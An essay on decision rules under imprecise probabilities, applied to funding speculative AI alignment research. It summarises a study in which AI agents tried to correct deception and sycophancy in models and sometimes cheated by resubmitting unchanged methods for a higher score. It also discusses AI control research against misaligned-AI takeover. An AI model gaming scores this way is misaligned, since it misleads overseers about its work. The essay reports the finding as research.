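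Klibanoff and colleagues derive the weights from the bets a person would make about which probability is right. They acknowledge that the answer may be impossible to verify, and suggest using bets on verifiable events that correspond to the different probabilities. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the model from preferences among ordinary options. They study the special case where the person believes data could reveal the true probabilities. That assumption is fair for a coin that can be tossed thousands of times, but an alignment agenda succeeds or fails once, and one result would do little to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance.

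### Minimax regret

Minimax regret requires neither an optimism weight nor second-order weights. An option's regret at a given probability of success is the amount by which its expected value falls short of the best available option's. The funder finds each option's largest regret across the range of probabilities, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

If the funder chooses the agenda, the largest regret is 9 units, which occurs when the odds of success are 0.1 percent and the agenda is worth 1 unit while the safe option is worth 10. If the funder chooses the safe option, the largest regret is 90 units, which occurs when the odds are 10 percent and the agenda is worth 100 units while the safe option is worth 10. The agenda has the smaller maximum regret, so the funder should choose it.

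With one agenda and one safe option, minimax regret leads to the same choice as an optimism weight of 50 percent. Both rules favour the agenda whenever the safe option is worth less than 50.5 units, the midpoint between 1 and 100. In the standard example, the lower end of the range hardly affects the choice, because reducing it to zero would raise the agenda's largest regret only from 9 to 10 units. The upper end matters much more, and if it were below 1.9 percent, both rules would favour the safe option.

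If the funder can divide the budget and returns are proportional to spending, minimax regret recommends a mixture. Let x be the agenda's share. At 0.1 percent, the regret is 9x, because every part of the budget that goes to the agenda loses value. At 10 percent, it is 90(1 − x), because every part that goes to the safe option does. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

9x = 90(1 − x), so x = 90 ÷ 99 = about 91 percent.

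The remaining 9 percent goes to the safe option, and the largest regret falls from 9 units to about 8.2. The agenda's share declines gradually as the safe option improves, to about 71 percent if the safe option is worth 30 units and about 10 percent if it is worth 90. Among the other rules in this section, only the smooth model with a concave φ can also lead a funder in this situation to split the budget. Under the rest, the funder would put the whole budget into one option.

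The most serious difficulty with minimax regret is menu dependence, meaning that adding an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the funder could also pay for a campaign to steer researchers away from the agenda's approach. If the agenda's chance of success were 0.1 percent, the campaign would be worth 120 units, since it would save researchers from a dead end. If the chance were 10 percent, it would be worth −50 units, since it would draw them away from promising work. Between these two probabilities, the campaign's value changes linearly.

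| Option | Regret at 0.1 percent | Regret at 10 percent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 119 | 0 | 119 |
| Safe option | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| Campaign | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The funder should now choose the safe option. The campaign has the largest regret of the three, but including it reverses the order of the other two. A staff member who dislikes the agenda could exploit this by adding the campaign to the list of proposals.

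Defenders of minimax regret can say that how much a funder misses depends on what was available. At 0.1 percent, the campaign would have produced 120 units, and a funder who chose the agenda would have missed almost all of them. This explains why the regrets change, but not why the change should affect the choice between the agenda and the safe option, since the funder learns nothing new about either from the campaign being available. The funder also cannot dismiss the campaign as a bad option, because it is the best one when the odds are lowest.

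### Preferring an option to some degree

The rules so far either select an option or result in a tie. In his 2026 essay against maximality, Magnus Vinding treats justification as a matter of degree. He wants a comparison that also shows how strongly the range of expected values supports one option over another.

Vinding objects that maximality responds too abruptly to small changes. In the standard example, raising the value of success from 9,999 to 10,001 units changes funding the agenda from permitted to required. He finds it implausible that such a tiny change should have this effect when much larger ones, such as an increase from 200 to 9,999 units, make no difference. He accepts that unanimity across the credal set may be enough for a full preference, but thinks a funder can have some reason to prefer an option without it.

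In his illustrative proposal, an option that has a higher expected value at every probability in the set is better to degree 1. In other cases, he compares the midpoints of the options' ranges:

degree to which A is better than B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

The agenda's range has a midpoint of 50.5 and a half-width of 49.5, while the safe option is worth exactly 10 units. The agenda's midpoint is 40.5 units higher, so the agenda is better to degree 40.5 ÷ 49.5, or about 0.82. If the safe option were worth 99 units, it would be better than the agenda to degree 0.98, although maximality would still permit either. Vinding suggests that the degree could guide how much to stake on an option and how much effort to put into learning more.

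He defends the midpoint by arguing that any other point in the range would introduce a bias towards optimism or pessimism. The midpoint also keeps the largest distance to any expected value in the range as small as possible. He doesn't claim that it is the only reasonable choice, and thinks the case for degrees of preference can hold without it.

The midpoint only partly answers Vinding's complaint about maximality, that one dissenting probability can override a near-consensus. Suppose four reviewers estimate a 0.5 percent chance of success and a fifth estimates 10 percent. The midpoint is 5.25 percent, so the fifth reviewer's estimate outweighs the other four. Vinding suggests adding information about which probabilities are better supported. A commenter on the essay replied that the set itself gives no reason to treat any probability in it as an outlier, so Vinding would need to explain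 where the extra information comes from.

### When the background changes the ranking

One of the competition's judges raised a different objection, that adding the same background prospect to both options can reverse their ranking. Vinding worked out an example with a credal set with four extreme points.

| Prospect | Expected values at the four points | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
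| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Background | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

When A and B are compared alone, A is better than B to degree 0.5. Adding the background makes B better than A to degree 0.5, although the difference between them at each point stays the same.

Vinding replies that this may be a reasonable result. The background is bad where A does best and good where B does worst, so it changes the range of total value each option could lead to. Someone who cares about that range should therefore take the background into account. He adds that the reversal can occur only where maximality gives no ranking anyway. He concedes that it would be highly implausible for adding the same consequences to two actual outcomes to change which was better.

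For a funder, the background includes everything other than the grant that affects the world's prospects, so the ranking of two proposals could depend on events that neither would influence. The same is true of Γ-maximin and α-maxmin. In Vinding's example, A scores 1 unit more than B under every optimism weight when the background is left out, and 1 unit less when it is included.

The judge suggested looking at the midpoint of the differences between two options instead. Since the background cancels out of the differences, it can't affect the comparison. In the example, the differences run from −1 to 1, so A and B tie with or without it. But the judge noted that this rule can go in circles. Suppose three reviewers assess three agendas:

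| Agenda | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 units | 10 units | 0 units |
| B | 0 units | 20 units | 10 units |
| C | 10 units | 0 units | 20 units |

Agenda A may be better than B by as much as 20 units or worse by as much as 10, so the midpoint of the differences favours A. The same rule favours B over C, and C over A. A funder who compared the agendas two at a time could therefore keep switching between them indefinitely. Minimax regret avoids this cycle by comparing all three at once, and they tie. But comparing them together also makes the rule menu-dependent, meaning that its ranking of two agendas can change when a third is added or removed.

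Another judge, Anthony DiGiovanni, doubted that a graded rule would help with large questions about the long-run future. If the ends of the range are extremely vague, the midpoint is too, and nobody can say which option has the higher midpoint. Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unsettled, but expects far fewer of them than under maximality. That expectation seems right for the standard example, where the upper end would have to fall from 10 percent to below 1.9 percent before the midpoint favoured the safe option. It is less convincing when it is unclear whether an agenda would help or do harm.

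### Letting the stakes determine the range

The decision theorist Brian Hill (2013, 2019) takes account of how confident a person is without turning that confidence into second-order probabilities. The person has nested sets of probabilities, called credal sets, and the wider sets represent judgements held more firmly. The more important the decision, the wider the set the person should use.

A funder might be fairly confident that the agenda's chance of success is between 2 and 5 percent, and very confident only that it is between 0.1 and 10 percent. For a small grant, the funder could use the narrower range. With the standard example's values, the agenda is then worth between 20 and 50 units, always more than 10. For a grant large enough to need the wider range, the funder would apply a further rule, such as Γ-maximin, and might reject the same agenda.

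A rule that requires more confidence when the stakes are higher matches the common view that an organisation should demand firmer evidence before it commits a large part of its budget. Under such a rule, ten small grants to one agenda might pass when a single large grant would fail, unless the funder treats them as one decision. The funder has to decide how quickly the required confidence rises with the stakes, and the evidence about the agenda doesn't determine that.

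### What could justify a weight or a function

Klibanoff and colleagues regard attitudes to ambiguity as tastes, like attitudes to risk. They assume that a person keeps the same attitude when the evidence changes. If so, a funder could work out the right weight from a simpler case. For example, someone whose optimism weight is 30 percent would value a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from Ellsberg's unknown urn at $30.

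A funder who follows α-maxmin should therefore reject the agenda only if that bet seems worth less than about $9. Valuing the bet so low would be very cautious, since the funder could get an even chance of winning by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour. Under Γ-maximin, which is even more cautious, the bet is worth nothing.

The same test counts against using a logarithm in the smooth model. The logarithm of zero is negative infinity, so a person who gave any weight to an urn with no red balls would have to value the bet on red at nothing. With half the weight on an all-red urn and half on an all-black one, the square root makes the bet worth $25. If the logarithm undervalues the bet on the urn, the funder has no good reason to use it to value the agenda.

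The test has limits, because people may react differently to unknown odds around one half than to unknown long odds, and a funder's attitude to a $100 prize may be a poor guide to grants that affect many people. The funder's taste is also a weak justification for spending someone else's money. A foundation could ask its donors or trustees the question about the urn instead of its staff. They wouldn't need to agree on a price, because any answer above $9 leads to the same verdict on the standard example.

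## Where the range comes from and whether its lower end is above zero

The decision rules take the range of 0.1 to 10 percent as given, but a funder has to estimate it. They can break success into steps and estimate the chance of each, or count how often similar programmes have succeeded. These methods can produce very different lower ends. The difference matters most under Γ-maximin, because a large enough prize can justify funding the agenda if the lower end is 0.1 percent, but no prize can if it is zero.

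### Four steps to success

Suppose the agenda produces its 1,000 units only if four things happen. The figures are illustrative, and each one after the first applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda targets the real problem | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| It succeeds technically | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| It finishes in time to matter | 20 percent | 50 percent |
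| AI companies adopt the result | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| All four | 0.1 percent | 10 percent |

The last row comes from multiplying each column:

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1

The highest product is a hundred times the lowest. Technical success accounts for a factor of ten, as much as the other three steps combined. Narrowing technical success to between 10 and 25 percent would shrink the product's range to between 0.2 and 5 percent, which still includes the break-even probability of 1 percent.

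The ends of the range are correct only if the probabilities of all four steps can be at their lowest together, and at their highest together. That may be impossible for the first two, because an agenda that directly addresses the hardest part of alignment is more likely to target the real problem but less likely to solve it. Suppose the funder's evidence allows only two views: 50 percent for the target and 5 percent for technical success, or 20 percent for the target and 50 percent for technical success. The product of all four probabilities is then at least 0.25 percent and at most 4 percent.

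Other steps are probably correlated. If AI progress is fast, researchers have less time to finish their work and companies have less time to adopt it, so someone who is pessimistic about one of these steps should probably be pessimistic about the other.

A Bayesian with precise probabilities could dismiss the extreme combinations as unlikely. If each step had a one in ten chance of being near the bottom of its range, and the steps were independent, all four would be near the bottom only once in 10,000 cases. A funder who has chosen not to put weights on the range can't argue this way and needs evidence that rules a combination out, such as the conflict between ambition and tractability.

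The range also depends on how many steps the funder lists. If the funder added a fifth step, that later developments do not make the result obsolete, and gave it a chance of 50 to 90 percent, the range would fall to between 0.05 and 9 percent. Halving the lower end doubles the prize required under Γ-maximin, from 10,000 units to 20,000. The fifth step may be a real condition that the funder had overlooked, or the funder may already have allowed for it in the other estimates.

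### Evidence from 2026

Recent forecasts suggest that the range for finishing in time should be wider than 20 to 50 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the survey's panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

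The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three forecasters gives a 60 percent chance of this by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The group estimates that progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario. At 75 percent of that scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

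Suppose an agenda must finish before the relevant milestone and would finish at the start of 2035. On the AI Futures forecaster's figures, it has a 20 percent chance of finishing in time. On the median expert's figures, the chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent, so the agenda has at least an 80 percent chance of finishing in time. Raising the upper estimate for finishing in time from 50 to 80 percent would raise the top of the overall range from 10 to 16 percent.

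Part of this gap exists because the forecasters answered different questions. An automated coder could arrive years before a system that outperforms professionals in every office job, and the AI Futures figures assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. The funder has to decide which milestone to treat as the deadline. The earlier one is more relevant if the agenda's results have to shape the systems that will automate AI research.

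Recent progress gives some reason to take the faster forecasts seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked respondents to predict the longest software task that AI systems could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is only one benchmark. Forecasts also change quickly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 did so. A funder who bases this step's range on the latest forecasts alone may have to redo it within months.

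Evidence of technical success is more encouraging for some agendas than for others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and tested the results on public benchmarks. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

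The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

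These results justify a higher estimate for technical success, and perhaps for finishing in time, if a benchmark can measure the agenda's goal. They provide little support for agendas that are speculative because nobody knows how to check an answer. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

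An agenda with better odds at one step may therefore have worse odds at another. A funder might give a benchmark-driven agenda a 30 to 70 percent chance of technical success but only a 5 to 20 percent chance of targeting the real problem, because benchmarks are only proxies for how a system will behave in use. With the other two steps unchanged, the overall range would be about 0.15 to 5.6 percent, which is narrower than before but still includes values above and below 1 percent.

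### A range from a track record

Instead of judging each step, a funder could rely on how earlier programmes turned out. Peter Walley's 1996 paper *Inferences from Multinomial Data* introduced a method for this, the imprecise Dirichlet model. His example is a closed bag of marbles whose contents are unknown. Before anyone draws a marble, the model gives the chance of red as anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the range narrows with each draw.

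If a of n earlier programmes succeeded, the range for the next one is

lowest chance = a ÷ (n + s)

highest chance = (a + s) ÷ (n + s).

The number s acts as a count of extra programmes with unseen results. We calculate the lowest chance as if they all failed and the highest as if they all succeeded. For example, if six draws from the bag produce one red marble and s = 2, the chance that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8, or 12.5 to 37.5 percent.

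The choice of s determines how fast the range narrows. Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial width. If s is close to zero, a single success makes the next one almost certain, while if s is extremely large, no realistic amount of evidence makes much difference. Bernard recommends 1 or 2, partly because the resulting ranges include the answers of several standard Bayesian methods, but says that the question is not settled.

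This table uses s = 2 and the standard example, in which success is worth 1,000 units and the safe option 10.

| Record | Chance of success | Agenda's expected value | Γ-maximin requires funding if success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 9.1 percent | 0 to 91 units | No amount is enough |
| 1 of 20 | 4.5 to 13.6 percent | 45 to 136 units | 220 units |
| 0 of 200 | 0 to 0.99 percent | 0 to 9.9 units | No amount is enough |
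| 1 of 200 | 0.5 to 1.5 percent | 5 to 15 units | 2,020 units |

The lower end stays at zero until a programme succeeds, however many have failed. A funder using Γ-maximin then rejects the agenda, even if success would be worth a trillion units. One success in 20 programmes raises the lower end to 4.5 percent, and funding the agenda is then the better choice under every rule in the standard example. If all funders combined this model with Γ-maximin, nobody would fund a new kind of research, so it could never have its first success.

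The lower end is zero because the funder has claimed to know nothing except the record. The model therefore starts from a set of prior opinions about the success rate, including some arbitrarily close to zero, and 20 failures do not exclude those. Success still has some chance under every opinion in the set, so the zero does not mean that success is impossible.

Rules that also use the best case are much less sensitive to the lower end of the range. With no successes in 20 programmes, a funder using an optimism weight should choose the agenda if the weight is above 11 percent, compared with about 9 percent when the lower end is 0.1 percent. Minimax regret also still favours the agenda, whose largest regret is 10 units, compared with 81 for the safe option.

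A funder who has reasons for optimism besides the record can start from a narrower set of prior opinions. Bernard describes an earlier version of Walley's model, for cases with two outcomes, that allows this. If t is the chance of success before looking at the record, the updated chance is

(a + s × t) ÷ (n + s).

Suppose t runs from 0.1 to 10 percent, the range from the four steps, and none of 20 earlier programmes succeeded. With s = 2, the updated range is about 0.009 to 0.9 percent. The lower end is now above zero, but the whole range is below the break-even probability, so the funder would reject the agenda under every rule. Setting s = 2 gives the reasoning about the four steps only as much weight as two observed programmes. If the funder gives it as much weight as 20, the range is 0.05 to 5 percent and the rules give different answers again. The record does not determine how much weight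 the reasoning should get, and a detailed case for one agenda might deserve more weight than the failures of loosely similar ones.

### Which programmes are comparable

The model assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability. In effect, each earlier programme counts equally as evidence about the new agenda. Unlike marbles drawn from a well-shaken bag, for which this assumption is reasonable, research programmes differ in method, staff and difficulty, so the funder has to decide which ones to count.

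In an invented example with s = 2, a narrow class of three failed programmes that used nearly the same approach gives a range of 0 to 40 percent. A broad class of 500 ambitious research programmes from many sciences, of which 30 succeeded, gives about 6.0 to 6.4 percent. The second range is narrower only because the broad class has more members. Its width doesn't account for any doubt about whether a success in, say, materials science is evidence about alignment. Real classes would raise the same difficulty.

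A funder who cannot choose between the two classes could include every probability that either supports, which would restore the range of 0 to 40 percent. Under Γ-maximin, the funder would then reject the agenda because of the three failures in one class, even though the other contains 30 successes.

The range also depends on how success is defined. A programme might count as a success if other researchers built on it, or only if it made a deployed system safer. More programmes meet the first definition, but the resulting range then gives the odds of a kind of success that may be worth far less than 1,000 units. Counting programmes that are still running as failures also makes a young field look worse than it is.

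Walley designed the model so that its answers do not depend on how people divide up the possible outcomes. If the funder sorts 20 failures into dead ends, abandoned projects and partial results, the range for success stays at 0 to 9.1 percent. Under a common Bayesian alternative, which adds one imaginary case to each category, splitting the failures into these three groups would lower the chance of success from 1/22 to 1/24. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* presents another model that gives lower and upper probabilities without assuming how many categories there are, but with either model the funder still has to decide which programmes to count.

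### When the agenda might do harm

So far, the worst an agenda could do was fail. Suppose it might also do harm as large as the benefit of success, a loss of 1,000 units, and that the chance of this is between 0 and 0.5 percent. The lowest expected value combines the lowest chance of success with the highest chance of harm:

0.001 × 1,000 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 1 − 5 = −4 units.

The highest expected value is still 100 units, but the lowest is now negative, so raising the stakes lowers it further. Multiplying all the outcomes by 1,000 would take the agenda's lowest expected value from −4 units to −4,000, whereas without the possibility of harm it would rise from 1 unit to 1,000.

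| Highest chance of harm | Lowest expected value | Γ-maximin requires funding if success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| 0.05 percent | 0.5 units | 20,000 units |
| 0.09 percent | 0.1 units | 100,000 units |
| 0.1 percent | 0 units | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 percent | −4 units | No amount is enough |

If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the lowest expected value stops being positive when the highest chance of harm reaches the lowest chance of success. Speculative agendas are especially vulnerable to this because their lowest chance of success is so small. A 0.5 percent chance of harm would barely reduce the lowest expected value of a conventional project that had at least a 50 percent chance of producing the same benefit.

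Under maximality, the funder may still choose the agenda but never has to, however large the stakes. If the optimism weight is below about 3.8 percent, the funder should reject the agenda at any stakes. Under minimax regret, the funder should still choose the agenda in the standard example, because its maximum regret is 14 units, compared with 90 for rejecting it.

Pairing the lowest chance of success with the highest chance of harm may be a mistake, because an influential agenda may be more likely both to succeed and to do damage, while one that nobody notices does neither. Suppose the chance of harm is always one twentieth of the chance of success. The chance of harm then runs from 0.005 to 0.5 percent, almost the same range as before, but the agenda's lowest expected value is 0.95 units instead of −4. The sign of the lowest expected value therefore depends on how success and harm are connected,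 as well as on their ranges.

### Unawareness

A funder can estimate the chance of harm only for consequences that someone has thought of. DiGiovanni's argument against ranking actions by their overall consequences starts from this limit. There are many consequences no one has thought of, and people understand the others only in broad categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", that cover very different futures. He therefore calculates each action's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details, and compares the results using maximality.

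He gives a worked example about AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In the example, this research lowers the chance of a permanent takeover by misaligned AI by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a future under benevolent human control by 1 point. With one set of guesses about how good each future would be, the net effect is 0.0058 on his scale of value. If the future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, the net effect is −0.0122. The research changes the odds by the same amount in both cases, so evidence that it works as intended would not settle whether its net effect is positive or negative.

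Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, disagree. They argue that the effects of our actions on the far future are often what matters most, and that any plausible amount of imprecision leaves this conclusion intact. They test it with figures that they consider unreasonably pessimistic. Suppose the future will contain only 10¹⁴ people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and spending $1 billion reduces that chance by 0.001 percent of its size. The spending then saves

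10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives,

or 0.001 lives per $100. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper puts the best near-term programmes at about 0.025 lives per $100, so these figures would favour the near-term programmes. Greaves and MacAskill do not think that any reasonable credal set contains a probability assignment this pessimistic. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt such figures as a single precise opinion.

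They also discuss unawareness. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have supported the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever considering the benefits of science. They accept that people today probably have similar blind spots, so they add a "catch-all" state to the calculation to cover every possibility that nobody has thought of. Discovering one of those possibilities might change the answer later, but they think this does not make a decision based on today's knowledge irrational.

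DiGiovanni includes a catch-all too, so the dispute is about what number to assign it. He thinks the evidence hardly narrows that number, because the possibilities people have noticed are a biased sample. People tend to explore ideas that interest them or that others around them discuss, and nobody knows whether the resulting bias favours a given action or counts against it.

Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic calculation doesn't answer his point, because shrinking the three figures brings the number of lives saved closer to zero but can never make it negative. They address harm separately, writing of AI safety research that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". That is a good reply to someone who does insist on this, but a funder can include in the credal set a probability assignment on which harm is at least as likely as success,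 without believing it. One such assignment is enough to bring the lower end down to zero or below.

The strength of DiGiovanni's argument depends on whether such an assignment is reasonable or merely conceivable. If people have searched hard for serious harms from an agenda and found only far-fetched ones, that is some evidence against large hidden harms. But for a speculative agenda, the evidence would have to be very strong. If the lowest chance of success is 0.1 percent, the search would have to bring the chance of an equally large hidden harm below 0.1 percent.

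West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, tries to measure how much unawareness remains. He treats it as a shortage of thinking time, because people often already have the relevant facts and have not yet worked out what follows from them. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and R the expected squared change in that estimate if the person went on thinking indefinitely. If the person cannot predict the direction of the change, then

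chance that further thought reverses the ranking ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v²/R).

If the square root of R is 10 units, the chance of a reversal is at most 1 in 10 when the agenda seems 30 units better than the safe option, and at most 1 in 2 when it seems only 10 units better.

West proposes estimating R from how much earlier reflection changed the estimate. The chess program Stockfish similarly searches for longer when its top-ranked move keeps changing. West's method works only if people tend to think of the most important considerations first, which he calls his key controversial claim. A commenter objected that chess programs learn what to look for from huge numbers of games, while the future may not resemble anything people have experienced. West replied that the formula holds regardless, but agreed that some scepticism about the estimate of R is warranted.

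His formula can help a funder decide whether to keep thinking, but it needs a single value for v, so it is less useful to a funder who has only a range. In the example with harm, v ranges from −14 to 90 units relative to the safe option. More reflection might narrow that range, but the formula gives no way to choose a starting value.

### Evidence that would settle the sign

A track record can settle the sign if it counts harms as well as successes. Bernard gives the imprecise Dirichlet model's formula for an average. Applied to research programmes, it is

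lowest expected value = (total value of past results + s × worst possible result) ÷ (n + s).

With s = 2, this amounts to adding two unseen programmes that both turned out as badly as possible. If success is worth 1,000 units and the worst harm is −1,000, a record of 20 programmes gives these results:

| Successes minus harms | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | −91 units |
| 1 | −45 units |
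| 2 | 0 units |
| 3 | 45 units |

For the lower end to be above zero, the record must therefore contain at least three more successes than harms, however many programmes it covers. A first success was enough when the worst outcome was failure, but it no longer is. If the funder can show that the worst harm would be less than half as large as the benefit of success, one success with no harms is enough again.

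A record without successes cannot establish a positive lower end, although a long record of harmless programmes would put an upper limit on the estimated chance of harm. The funder would need about 2,000 such programmes to bring the highest estimate of harm below 0.1 percent, which is the lowest chance of success in the standard example. No such record exists for alignment research, so the case for a positive lower end has to rest on how the particular agenda works. Useful evidence might include a small-scale demonstration that raises the lowest estimate for technical success, or a reason why the agenda could do serious harm only in circumstances where it was also likely to succeed.

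This kind of evidence cannot resolve DiGiovanni's worry about the far future. A funder can observe whether a method made a system safer and whether companies adopted it, but not how it will affect the next thousand years. The funder can therefore use evidence to settle whether the lower end is above zero only by assuming that a safer system is a good outcome.

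## Caution about the world or about one's own contribution

The calculations so far have mostly counted what a grant would add to the world, treating the danger the world faces without it as known. A funder of alignment research may be just as unsure about that danger as about the agenda's chance of success. A funder who dislikes ambiguity then has to decide whether to be cautious about the total value of the world or about the difference made, meaning how much better the world is than if the funder had done nothing. These two kinds of caution can lead to opposite decisions about the same grant.

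### One grant, two verdicts

Suppose a good future is worth 10,000 units and a catastrophic one is worth nothing. Without the agenda, the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 50 percent. If a catastrophe is coming, the agenda has a 0.1 to 10 percent chance of averting it. The evidence does not connect the two ranges, so the credal set includes every combination. The safe option adds 3 units whether or not the catastrophe happens.

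If c is the chance of catastrophe without the agenda and q is the agenda's chance of averting it, the expected values are:

difference the agenda makes = 10,000 × c × q

total value with the agenda = 10,000 × (1 − c) + 10,000 × c × q.

| Option | Total value | Difference made |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5,000 to 9,500 | 0 |
| Safe option | 5,003 to 9,503 | 3 |
| Agenda | 5,005 to 9,550 | 0.5 to 500 |

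Under Γ-maximin, a funder who judges total value should choose the agenda, because 5,005 is more than 5,003, but a funder who judges the difference made should choose the safe option, because 3 is more than 0.5.

Both funders assume the worst case for the agenda, a 0.1 percent chance of working, but they assume opposite extremes for the chance of catastrophe. A funder who is cautious about the world assumes 50 percent, which is worst for the world and makes the agenda most likely to be needed, whereas one who is cautious about their own contribution assumes 5 percent, which is worst for that contribution because the agenda is then probably unnecessary.

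The two funders choose differently only when the safe option is worth between 0.5 and 5 units. If it were worth 10, as in the standard example, both would choose it.

Several other rules produce the same result whether the funder judges the expected total or only the expected difference an option makes. The total is the expected value of doing nothing plus that difference. A precise Bayesian assigns a single expected value to doing nothing, which adds the same amount to every option's total and so doesn't affect the choice. Maximality, E-admissibility and minimax regret compare the options at one probability assignment at a time, so the value of doing nothing cancels out. In this example, maximality and E-admissibility permit either option. Minimax regret favours the agenda, whose largest regret is 2.5 units, compared with 497 for the safe option.

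Averaging the highest and lowest expected values does not avoid the conflict and can reverse it. This table shows how much the safe option would have to be worth to tie with the agenda.

| Optimism weight | Judging total value | Judging the difference made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Γ-maximin) | 5 units | 0.5 units |
| 1 percent | 5.45 units | 5.50 units |
| 10 percent | 9.50 units | 50.45 units |
| 50 percent | 27.50 units | 250.25 units |

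Judging total value favours the agenda more than judging its contribution does only if the optimism weight is below about 1 percent. The agenda contributes the most, 500 units, when the danger is high and the research is effective. The world's total is then 5,500 units, which is neither the best nor the worst case, so a rule based only on the best and worst totals leaves this possibility out. Caution about the world therefore does not always favour research against catastrophe.

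The conflict also depends on the two ranges being unconnected. They could be connected, because if alignment is hard, catastrophe is likely and any one agenda will probably fail. Suppose the agenda's chance of averting the catastrophe falls steadily from 10 to 0.1 percent as the danger rises from 5 to 50 percent. The smallest difference it could make is then 5 units instead of 0.5, while its lowest total is still 5,005. Γ-maximin now favours the agenda on either basis.

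### Steady programmes, insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak finds that ambiguity aversion counts against programmes that try to prevent a catastrophe. She considers three kinds of programme: steady ones, such as malaria nets; existential insurance, which lowers the chance of something terrible; and existential lottery tickets, which raise the chance of something wonderful. Her examples of the last include SpaceX's programme to colonise Mars and research into extending human life indefinitely.

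In her model, the bad event is worth −100 units, the good event is worth 100, and the neutral case, in which neither happens, is worth 0. The steady programme adds slightly more than 1 unit in the neutral case. Insurance lowers the chance of the bad event by one percentage point, and the lottery ticket raises the chance of the good event by one percentage point. Each programme therefore adds 1 unit of expected value.

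Someone who avoids risk prefers insurance to the steady programme, and the steady programme to the lottery ticket. In Buchak's theory of risk, a person starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the bad and good events each have a 5 percent chance, and a risk-avoidant person squares the chances:

insurance adds 100 × (0.96² − 0.95²) = 1.91 units

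the lottery ticket adds 100 × (0.06² − 0.05²) = 0.11 units.

The steady programme adds 1 unit, so it comes between them. A person who seeks risk has the opposite ranking.

Buchak introduces ambiguity by letting the change in probability be one percentage point plus or minus some margin. With a margin of half a point, insurance and the lottery ticket are each worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units. A risk-neutral person with an optimism weight of 25 percent values both at 0.75 units, less than the 1 unit from the steady programme. Insurance and the lottery ticket tie because a unit counts the same in expected value whether it relieves a disaster or improves a world that is already good.

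The attitudes can also combine:

| | Avoids risk | Neutral about risk | Seeks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to ambiguity | Lottery ticket last, either of the others first | Steady programme first, others tied | Insurance last, either of the others first |
| Neutral about ambiguity | Insurance, steady programme, lottery ticket | All tied | Lottery ticket, steady programme, insurance |
| Seeks ambiguity | Insurance first, order of the others varies | Insurance and lottery ticket tied, steady programme last | Lottery ticket first, order of the others varies |

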